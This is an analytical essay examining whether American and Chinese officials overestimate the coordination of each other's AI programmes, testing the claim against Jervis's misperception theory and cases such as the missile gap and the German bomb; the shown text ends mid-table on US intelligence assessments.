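# Do the United States and China overestimate each other's AI programmes?

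## The argument and how it can be tested

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). American companies build most of the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), and Chinese companies build their closest rivals. Politicians, executives and journalists often describe this as a race between two states.

Some analysts think the AI race between the United States and China is partly a mistake. They think officials in each country see the other's AI programme as more centrally directed, faster and more aggressive than it is, and speed up their own in response. An AI programme here means everything a country's government, companies and laboratories do to develop and use AI, whether or not anyone directs the whole. If these analysts are right, both governments are taking risks, above all with safety, to compete with a rival they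 overestimate. If they are wrong and officials believe them anyway, one country will reduce its efforts while facing a real competitor.

### Who is involved

Private companies develop most American AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train frontier models, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. The largest spenders are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The White House sets federal policy. Below it, the Commerce Department administers the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and houses a small centre that tests AI models. The Energy Department has the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the National Security Agency has the expertise in cyber operations. Congress writes the laws and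 approves federal spending.

China's main model developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, and Huawei designs domestic chips. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI strategy in July 2017. Under it, the National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which answers to a Communist Party commission, approves chatbots and similar services before they open to the public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) maps both countries' systems and finds that, in each, the people who know how to test a frontier model are mostly not the people with the authority to act on the result.

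### Four premises

Stated in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Officials on each side believe that the other's AI programme is centrally coordinated, fast and aggressive.
2. Those beliefs exceed the facts.
3. The beliefs change policy.
4. The changed policy strengthens the other side's beliefs.

Central coordination is the degree to which one authority sets a programme's goals, funds it, allocates its computing power and staff, and can stop it. An overestimate is a misperception, a belief that differs from what the evidence supports, whether officials had that evidence at the time or it emerged later.

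In one round, American officials might come to believe that Beijing is directing a national push for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. They would then tighten the export controls. Chinese officials would take the controls as proof that the American state and its companies are acting together to hold China down, and would put more public money into domestic chips. That spending would make American officials surer of the national push than they were at the start. Scholars of international relations call this a spiral, in which each side's reaction provokes a stronger one from the other.

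The explanation fails if any premise is false. If officials repeat the talk of a race in speeches but don't believe it, nobody has made an error about the rival, and the policy has other reasons. The explanation also fails if officials do believe it but would have chosen the same policy anyway. R. David Edelman, who was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, comes close to saying this about the United States in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Edelman calls the race "a rationalization of policy" in America and "more baked into the dynamic in China", but adds that some people on both sides sincerely see a race. If the American policy came first and the idea of a race came later, premise 3 fails for the United States.

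Premise 4 is what turns a mistake into a loop. Without it, one government overreacts, wastes some money, and the other side shrugs.

Premise 2 is odd because a spiral can occur without it. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither is wrong about anything. An article in China-US Focus describes such a dilemma in military AI, where both countries lack trust and good channels of communication, fear falling behind, and so speed up their investment. That account involves no misperception, so better intelligence about the rival would not end the competition and might make it worse. If premise 2 fails, there may still be a dangerous competition, but each country would be responding to a real rival rather than an exaggerated one, and correcting beliefs would be the wrong remedy.

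Each premise also has to hold separately for each country, which makes eight claims in all. American officials could easily be overrating Chinese coordination while Chinese officials judge the United States about right. That would be an American mistake, possibly a damaging one, but it would become a spiral only if Beijing responded to the resulting policies in ways that American officials took as confirming their view.

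Official statements can serve as initial evidence for premise 1, though private assessments are better. Testing premise 2 means comparing the belief with how the programme works. Premise 3 is harder to test because it depends on what a government would have done had it believed something else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle much, because some officials who favour the sales argue that having Chinese AI run on American chips is itself a way of winning.

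The best evidence for premise 4 is someone in one country citing the other country's policy as the reason for a change of mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained about the new American AI Action Plan, whose opening line says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the right kind of evidence, though it is only one remark, reported second-hand.

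### Who has made the argument

A 2024 Lancaster University paper, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, makes the argument about the American side only. It says that American analyses often oversimplify China's AI strategy as a top-down master plan carried out by the whole nation. Many of the same analyses then use this supposed coordination as a reason for the United States to adopt its own "whole-of-nation" or whole-of-government approach, in which all agencies work towards one goal. The paper adds that such narratives have already helped to produce the restrictions on chip sales.

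The paper relies on earlier scholarship for its claim about American analysts, and its own research concerns the Chinese side. It collects every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. There are 140, dating from 1988 to 2022, and they total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. The writers are mostly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined.

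Interest in the subject was minimal until 2015 and grew after a series of American events. In late 2014 the Pentagon introduced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the US military lead through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. Many Chinese strategists read those reports as a sign that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy, and Beijing published its own strategy within a year. The tone of the articles is anxious. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," wrote Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University. Only a very few authors warned against rushing.

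The paper shows that Chinese military writers watch the United States closely, admire it and fear falling behind it, but it does not show that their view is wrong. It treats the American lead as real, so it does not test premise 2 for China, and the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in its conclusion requires only anxiety on both sides. The sample is also biased, as the paper partly concedes, because people who write articles about military AI tend to want more of it, and portraying the United States as a threat helps their case. None of the articles states the official position of the armed forces.

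Other versions of the argument that address only the American error go further. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project, meaning a secret, state-run and state-funded crash programme with a single technical goal, like the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War. They said the race to AGI is real, but it is between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the point more bluntly: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

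Transformer points to a financial motive for exaggerating China's AI programme. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. If that is typical, some of the misperception comes from people who stand to gain from it.

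These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues also find it far from clear that the two countries are racing, but they rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for this. They add their own conditional form of premise 4, which is that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

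The two-sided versions of the argument are shorter and offer less evidence. Edelman's contribution to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes defence officials in both capitals who, around 2020, were close to convinced that the other country was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. This is a very clear example of mutual misperception, but Edelman names no officials, and the belief concerned one military decision rather than the wider AI programmes. The misperception also didn't escalate. In November 2024 the two presidents declared that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

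Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race encourages policymakers to read even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive, and that this habit can become self-reinforcing. This is premise 4, but Xiao gives no cases to support it. Browne (2026) argues in *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities* that both powers project their doubts onto each other. Browne adds that Beijing wants to look invincible in the hope that Western countries will give up on their own manufacturing. Chinese officials may therefore have deliberately encouraged some of the American overestimation of China.

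There is also a case that the American picture is broadly correct. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* explains that Beijing governs by campaign, in which a national plan passes down to ever lower levels of government and ambitious officials study its wording for hints of what their superiors will reward. The US federal bureaucracy will not follow the American AI Action Plan with the same devotion. If Chinese plans do move people in this way, the American belief in Chinese coordination is at least partly justified, though it is unclear how far.

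### Coordination, speed, aim and capability

People who argue about whether China is "racing" are often arguing about different things, such as coordination, speed, aim or capability. Coordination concerns who is in charge. Speed is how fast a programme improves its AI or spreads it. Aim is what the people in the programme are trying to achieve, and the main division is between AGI and diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use in factories, offices and public services. Capability is what the models can do today. Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others.

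The American data-centre boom is fast and uncoordinated. Four companies are outbidding each other for chips, electricity and engineers, without orders from the government. China has similar competition. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes a meeting in Tokyo where an expert from a leading Chinese university spoke of hundreds of small and medium-sized AI companies competing to build and deploy new models.

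The American energy research programmes of the 1970s are an example of the opposite case, a programme that is coordinated and slow. After the oil shocks, the federal government chose the goal and paid for the research. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that these programmes are generally viewed less favourably than the bomb or the moon landing. Money explains part of the difference. The energy programmes received a little under $3.4 billion a year in 2008 dollars, against roughly $4.4 billion for the Manhattan Project, according to Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*, and the gap was much wider as a share of the economy.

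Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* reports another explanation, which researchers published in *Research Policy* in 2010. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the moon rocket, so their success did not depend on anyone else adopting them. Energy technology succeeds only if millions of households and firms adopt it. The same is true of AI if the aim is diffusion. A government that wants AI in every factory faces a task like those of the 1970s, and a Manhattan-style project would not help much.

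This makes it important to know what a given writer means by the comparison. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) draws lessons about talent and steady research funding, though its title suggests a claim about central command. A country could have plenty of talent and funding under dozens of authorities that barely coordinate.

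People also confuse a programme's aim and capability with its coordination. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously and want it everywhere, but AGI is mostly not their overriding goal. That is a claim about aim, and it could be true whether the programme is tightly run or chaotic.

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that in some ways matches the American frontier at a fraction of the price. Browne writes that it shocked the Trump administration, and not for the first time. But it could have shocked officials only if they had underestimated its makers. American officials may well have overestimated Chinese coordination while underestimating Chinese capability.

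### Six questions

Coordination is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. It is also the one most easily judged unfairly, because a subsidy can look like a master plan in one country and ordinary industrial policy in the other. Asking the same six questions about both countries corrects for this: who sets the goal, who pays, who controls the computing power, who directs the staff, who decides on publication and sale, and who can stop the work.

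The Manhattan Project is at the far end of the scale. According to the US Department of Energy's history, President Roosevelt approved research on uranium in October 1939 because he believed the United States could not risk Hitler alone having atomic bombs. Committees of scientists and officers handled the early work. On 13 August 1942 the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, and in September it put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge. Groves held that the war required scientists to get from the laboratory to production in record time, even if that meant less scientific caution, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a page from OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. At its peak the project took 0.4 per cent of American economic output.

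| Question | A fully central answer | The Manhattan Project, 1942–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | One authority chooses it for everyone | The president: an atomic bomb, before Germany had one |
| Who pays? | The national government | The federal government |
| Who controls the computing power? | One authority owns it or can reassign it | No direct equivalent; the scarce goods were enriched uranium and plutonium, and the Army controlled the plants that made them |
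| Who directs the staff? | One authority can move people between tasks | Groves, through the Army and through contracts with companies and universities |
| Who decides on publication and sale? | One authority can order or forbid either | The government, which kept the work secret and was the only customer |
| Who can stop the work? | One authority can halt all of it | The president, through the Army |

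Even the Manhattan Project was a collaboration between the government, industry and science, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project* (2017). Private involvement alone therefore doesn't make a programme uncoordinated. Coordination depends on whether a company could have refused, sold to someone else or pursued another goal, and in 1943 no company could do any of these things with a bomb plant.

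State involvement alone doesn't make a programme central, either. In China, "the state" includes provinces and cities with their own budgets and ambitions, a mixture reflected in the title of American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. If ten provinces back ten rival companies, the money is public but nobody is coordinating them. American states and cities should also be considered separately from their national government. Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes an analysis of 200 official AI policy documents from the two countries, dated 2016 to July 2024. The analysis found that the national governments were heading in opposite directions, while local governments were arriving at strikingly similar solutions.

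Two more rules help make the comparison fair. The first is to distinguish the power to stop something from the power to direct it, since a regulator who can block a product doesn't necessarily decide what the company builds next. The second is to give less weight to a formal power that nobody has used than to one that somebody has.

The Manhattan Project is also a case of overestimating a rival's programme. In June 1942, two months before the US Army set up the Manhattan District, Hitler decided against a crash programme for a German bomb because Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected it to take three or four years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) gives this account and adds that Einstein and Leo Szilard, who had urged the American effort, later called their part in it the greatest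 mistake of their lives. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several of the project's scientists came to think that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven its haste. The Bulletin article nonetheless says the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb, given how little they knew about the German programme at the time.

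## Why governments overestimate a rival's coordination

The scientists who feared a German bomb in 1942 had almost no information about it, so their mistake could have been a one-off. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, thought governments routinely make similar mistakes. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) lists errors that states tend to make about each other, and the ninth is seeing the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis returned to the idea in a 1976 book, with the wording "centralized, planned, and coordinated", according to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*.

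The difference between discipline and planning matters a little, because a government can have either without the other. Discipline means that subordinates carry out their orders, and planning means that somebody intended the result.

Jervis treats hostility separately from coordination. His Hypothesis 8 is that decision-makers tend to think other states are more hostile than they are. The argument about AI combines the two in its first premise, that each side sees the other as both coordinated and aggressive. An official could be right that Beijing means harm but wrong that it is well organised, or the reverse.

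### How the error arises

Jervis attributes this error mainly to unfamiliarity with how the other government works. Officials see the outcome of a foreign government's decision, such as a speech, a budget or a missile test, but rarely the argument that came before it or which ministry lost. So they look for a single purpose that would explain the outcome, and they can usually find one. Jervis notes that the same officials know this method would fail on their own government's policies, because they know which agency fought a rule and which clause is there only because somebody needed a vote.

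Governments also underestimate how often people misunderstand or ignore orders. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, when a few men on both sides were disobeying orders.

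Narrow contacts have a similar effect. A government gets most of its information about another from that country's foreign ministry, and so mistakes the ministry's position for the whole government's. In 1918 the Allies wrongly believed that Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had been talking mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so.

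Jervis's article does not discuss published plans, but its explanation fits them too. A plan is the easiest part of a foreign programme to obtain, and it is tidier than the programme itself. An analyst who can't visit the factories can still read the targets, and may be tempted to treat them as actual output.

Once officials believe a rival is united, new evidence doesn't easily change their minds. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise the altered cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones. Jervis doesn't think holding on to a belief in this way is necessarily irrational, because anyone who revised a theory at every conflicting fact would never have a theory, and evidence about another state's intentions can nearly always be read in several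 ways. But the more ambiguous the evidence is, the more people interpret it to fit what they already believe.

People can overestimate a rival's coordination even when the rival is not secretive. In a footnote, Jervis mentions research on the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united, even though they worked in the same building. Managers and trade unions may make the same mistake, each assuming that the other side takes its orders from headquarters.

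Making decisions in groups may not correct the errors of individual members. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer of Harvard and colleagues, reports three large experiments on how groups handle biases that earlier research had linked to aggressive foreign policy. One is the intentionality bias, the habit of reading intent into what others do. The biases persisted in groups, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022). This finding is related to Jervis's hypothesis but does not test it, because someone can see intent behind a single act without believing in a master plan.

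### Prudence, exaggeration and deception

A government can also talk or act as if its rival were highly coordinated without making Jervis's error.

Sometimes it is being prudent. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability p that the rival has a crash programme. Doing nothing would cost L if the programme exists, and reacting would cost C if it doesn't. Reacting makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

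If p is 10 per cent and L is twenty times C, the left side is 2C and the right side is 0.9C, so the official should react. Nine times out of ten there will be no programme, and historians could call the threat imaginary even though the official believed nothing false. Jervis makes a similar comparison in words, and concludes that decision-makers who see too much hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting for it. C must also include the chance that the reaction frightens the rival into starting such a programme, which is easy to leave out.

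Asking officials for the odds shows whether they are being prudent or believe the rival is doing what they warn about. An official who says "one in ten, but we can't risk it" is making a different claim from one who says "they are doing it". Problems arise when other people mistake the first official's worst case for a forecast.

Exaggeration for gain differs from honest error because the speaker knows better or doesn't much care. A military service may want a larger budget, an opposition party a campaign issue, or an AI company public money. The best evidence of such exaggeration is private papers that contradict public statements, but these don't always settle the matter because people can come to believe what suits them. Jervis points out in *War and Misperception* (1988) that some decision-makers start with no clear view of a rival and form one to fit what they have already done.

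A government may also overestimate a rival's coordination because the rival has deliberately misled it. This is still a misperception, but remembering how messy their own government is, which can help officials who have merely forgotten, isn't enough to correct it. Officials facing a deliberate bluff need evidence that the rival doesn't control.

### The German atomic bomb

Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, says American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, the physicist who headed the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence on the German effort and based his warning on the assumption that German physicists were as clever and well informed as American ones, and had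 perhaps started sooner.

The assumption was partly correct. German scientists knew of the same possibilities at the same time, but they judged a bomb harder and riskier to build. That judgement led Hitler to decide against a crash programme, and according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans never turned their research into a large industrial effort.

Compton thought the Germans were much like the Americans, not better organised, and would therefore make the same choice. Analysts call this mirror-imaging. It differs slightly from the error Jervis described, but it can equally lead a government to believe in a rival crash programme that doesn't exist.

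While the United States was overestimating Germany's programme, Germany was underestimating America's. The Germans thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans, or anyone else, would succeed. So the United States sped up while Germany more or less stopped, and no spiral followed.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress toward a bomb. The British could account too easily for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no attempt to build industrial plant. Groves, by then a general, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but would not rule one out while any doubt remained. This was prudent, and Wellerstein adds that it was also convenient, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

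Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June, he told some of the same men that it *had been* in one. In November, the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers travelling with the invading armies, captured German papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

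Fear of a German bomb helped to push the Americans from research into production in 1942, as did their growing conviction that a bomb was feasible. Losing that fear changed very little. By late 1944 even the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, seem to have understood that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them left, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. The programme's new purpose was to use the bomb against Japan.

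For the same reason, the imaginary race with Germany doesn't explain every risk the project took. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives as an example the small risk of igniting the atmosphere that the scientists accepted at the first bomb test. But that test took place in July 1945, eight months after the Strasbourg papers and two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb was no longer what was hurrying them.

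### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with the range to hit the United States. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States was, and politicians and journalists called the difference the missile gap.

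In December 1957 the American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies later lowered the number several times. The table gives total missiles for the 1957 forecast and ICBMs or launchers ready to fire for every other entry.

| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in 1963 |
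|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | no forecast |
| February 1960, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force dissent | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| October 1963, looking back | 4, all of the first type | 105–120 |

The U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives the February 1960 figures and shows how the agencies reached them. The agencies had very little evidence about deployment, so they relied partly on calculating what a sensible Soviet planner would want. They calculated that the planner would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very confident of badly damaging the American bomber bases. They rejected that number because it would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They settled on 140 to 200, which seemed to fit the "deliberate and orderly tempo" of Soviet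 testing.

The intelligence agencies had explicitly rejected the idea of a Soviet crash programme, but their estimate was still too high by a factor of at least 35 if one counts only the four launchers that the Soviet Union had deployed. They had assumed a steady build-up instead, and that wasn't happening either. The CIA acknowledged in its review that the agencies had little idea that the Soviet Union might have trouble producing and deploying such a cumbersome missile.

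According to *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. Department of State, 1961), U.S. agencies had come to believe that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the clumsy first missiles and wait for a better type. This was a sensible, orderly decision. The Americans had misjudged the missile more than the people in charge of it. Jervis (1988) thought it worth exploring whether governments misjudge a rival's situation more often than its motives, and the missile gap looks like a case of misjudging the situation.

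But there was also disorder in the Soviet build-up. The U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) reported that "no well-defined strategic concept" seemed to have governed the Soviet long-range forces, and that their deployment had been uneven. Technical trouble had interrupted the ICBM programme for part of 1962. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship with a planned economy, where one authority could set the goal and pay for it, but the Americans had overestimated how smoothly and purposefully that central control worked.

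The missile gap also contained a good deal of prudence, exaggeration and deception, which makes it a poor specimen of pure error.

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and that June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper. Two years later Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that senior generals considered Khrushchev's boasts a bluff. Bird and Bird describe these events in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA and the Kennedy Library.

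The exaggeration came mostly from people concerned with budgets or elections. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, forecast about 200 ICBMs for mid-1961. The Army and the Navy forecast about 50. Bird and Bird write that the services took their positions believing that forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their shares of the American defence budget. That would explain the low forecasts as well as the high one, because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money. Opposition politicians used leaked intelligence to attack the Eisenhower administration.

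Out of prudence, the agencies decided not to treat a lack of firm evidence for deployment as evidence of no deployment. Sherman Kent, who led the drafting of the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence was so poor that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the threat was so important. A reader in Congress who saw "140–200" had no way of knowing about this reluctance.

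In August 1960, the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By the following summer, analysts could see that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites, and the estimate fell sharply between June and September 1961.

The same photographs showed that the agencies, using much the same methods, had overestimated one Soviet missile force and underestimated another. In February 1960 they had expected the Soviet Union to level off at about 250 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not America. By October 1963 they had identified about 675 launch positions for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. The categories don't match exactly, but the Soviet Union had clearly built far more than forecast. The agencies admitted that they still had trouble understanding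 why anyone would want so many.

Bird and Bird say the belief in a gap led to new science and engineering studies, financial help for students, and about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) adds that the belief influenced the very close 1960 presidential election and helped set patterns that lasted through the Cold War. Some of this would have happened anyway, because Sputnik and the missile test were real, and a country could react to them without misperceiving anything. Still, by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

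### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers, which would reason from stored knowledge by performing many logical steps in parallel. The ministry said publicly that it hoped they would also understand speech and translate between languages. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*.

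In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), put its cost at an extra $1 billion over the ten years to 1993. The Japanese government spent a little over $400 million on its project, The New York Times reported as the project was winding down in 1992. The American programme therefore cost more than twice as much as the Japanese one, though it also covered more.

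The coordination that Americans feared was partly real. The ministry set the goal, funded the work and created one institute, to which the big computer makers lent researchers. But the ministry couldn't make those companies base their own products on the institute's work, and they went on selling conventional computers. The institute built working parallel machines and a large body of software, but hardly anyone wanted them because ordinary computers had meanwhile improved so quickly. Observers who took the published goals as a forecast had overestimated the project's results far more than its coordination.

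Strategic Computing didn't produce machine intelligence either, though it paid for useful advances in computing. It is also doubtful how much of the programme was a response to Japan. Its showpieces were a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy, and the Japanese institute was building none of these. Japan's project made the programme easier to sell to Congress, but DARPA had plenty of its own reasons to want it, so this case only weakly supports the idea that a mistaken belief drives policy.

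### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American intelligence officers, scientists, military leaders and politicians had agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date.

Governments do not always overestimate their rivals. The Americans underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb programme, even though one would expect a government to overestimate a closed, hostile dictatorship working on such a frightening weapon. The programme was a full Manhattan-style project. Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, then head of the NKVD (the Soviet interior ministry), in charge of it in August 1945, and Soviet spies had obtained details of the American design.

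Strictly speaking, this does not contradict Jervis's hypothesis, which concerns coordination. An American official in 1948 could have believed both that Stalin controlled everything in the Soviet Union and that Soviet industry was too backward for that control to matter. A government can overestimate a rival's organisation while underestimating its results, and American reactions to Chinese AI models suggest the same combination. Either mistake harms policy, however, and someone who has learned only to discount threats will be unprepared for an event like the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

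The German and Soviet cases differ partly because of access to laboratories. Houghton notes that the Americans had correctly assessed the German bomb programme by 1944, but they did so by following an army into the laboratories, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Soviet secrecy hid a strong programme in 1949 and a weak one in 1960, so analysts can infer very little from secrecy alone about whether their estimate is too high or too low.

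### How common the error is

Three overestimates and one underestimate don't show that overestimates are three times as common, because nobody drew these cases at random. They are famous because somebody was badly wrong and the error had serious consequences. By contrast, one excellent forecast has no name and no literature. In September 1961, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 75–125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and in October 1963 it counted 105–120.

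The four cases also involve different mistakes. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates errors about a rival's capabilities from errors about its intentions, and warns that misperceptions are hard to identify and their effects hard to measure. The Americans misjudged a decision in the German case, a rocket and a deployment plan in the missile gap, the likely results of a research project in the Japanese case, and the speed of a programme in 1949. Only the missile gap comes close to what Jervis described, and Khrushchev encouraged that mistake.

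Jervis acknowledged in 1988 that scholars study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so they know little about whether countries that get along see each other accurately. He also noted that a single outcome can't refute a judgement of probability. If someone says there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival is aggressive and it turns out not to be, the estimate may still have been sound. Being right also doesn't prove that someone reasoned well. Jervis had observed in the 1968 article that Winston Churchill, whose view of Hitler in the 1930s happened to be correct, fitted each new fact into that view just as Neville Chamberlain fitted facts into his.

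Better evidence requires many judgements recorded before anyone knows the answer. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) provides this for overconfidence, using judgements from about 2,000 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. This error is large and well measured, but it doesn't show whether officials overestimate or underestimate a rival. An official who is too sure that China is running a secret crash programme is overconfident, and so is one who is too sure that it isn't.

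A comparable test of Jervis's hypothesis would take a large set of old estimates of how coordinated foreign programmes were, including the unremarkable ones, and compare them with archival records. None of these works attempts this. The hypothesis has a plausible mechanism and some good anecdotes to support it. That is enough reason to check what American and Chinese officials believe about each other's AI programmes, but not to presume that they are wrong.

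Comparing rivals' beliefs about each other can reveal a mistake without archival evidence. When House Democrats and Republicans each said that the other party was more united, at least one of them had to be wrong. The same would be true if American and Chinese officials each believed that the other country's AI programme was better coordinated than their own.

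## What Washington believes about China's programme

American officials broadly agree that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is spending public money to get there. They agree much less about how tightly Beijing controls the effort. AGI does not appear in the intelligence agencies' published pages on Chinese AI. The clearest description of a race to AGI is in a November 2024 report to Congress, which includes a recommendation for an American crash programme to build it.

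### The intelligence agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies and publishes their joint assessment of foreign threats every year. In 2024 the agencies focused on harmful uses of AI, such as fake content and authoritarian governments' surveillance of their own people, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A year later they described a national programme in which China was trying to overtake the United States in science and technology through an "aggressive, whole-of-government approach", with the state also directing private companies (ODNI, 2025).

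This is a clear claim of central coordination, and the agencies attached no reservations to it. But it covers all of Chinese technology, from power generation to biotechnology. On AI itself, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national-level strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This was already public, since the State Council published its strategy in 2017. The assessment doesn't address whether provinces and companies follow the strategy, which is harder to determine. The agencies also reported a boom in generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound), with many Chinese models appearing quickly, but this could equally be the result of uncoordinated competition.

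The following March, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) was milder. It called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and made no claim about who directs its programme.

| | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
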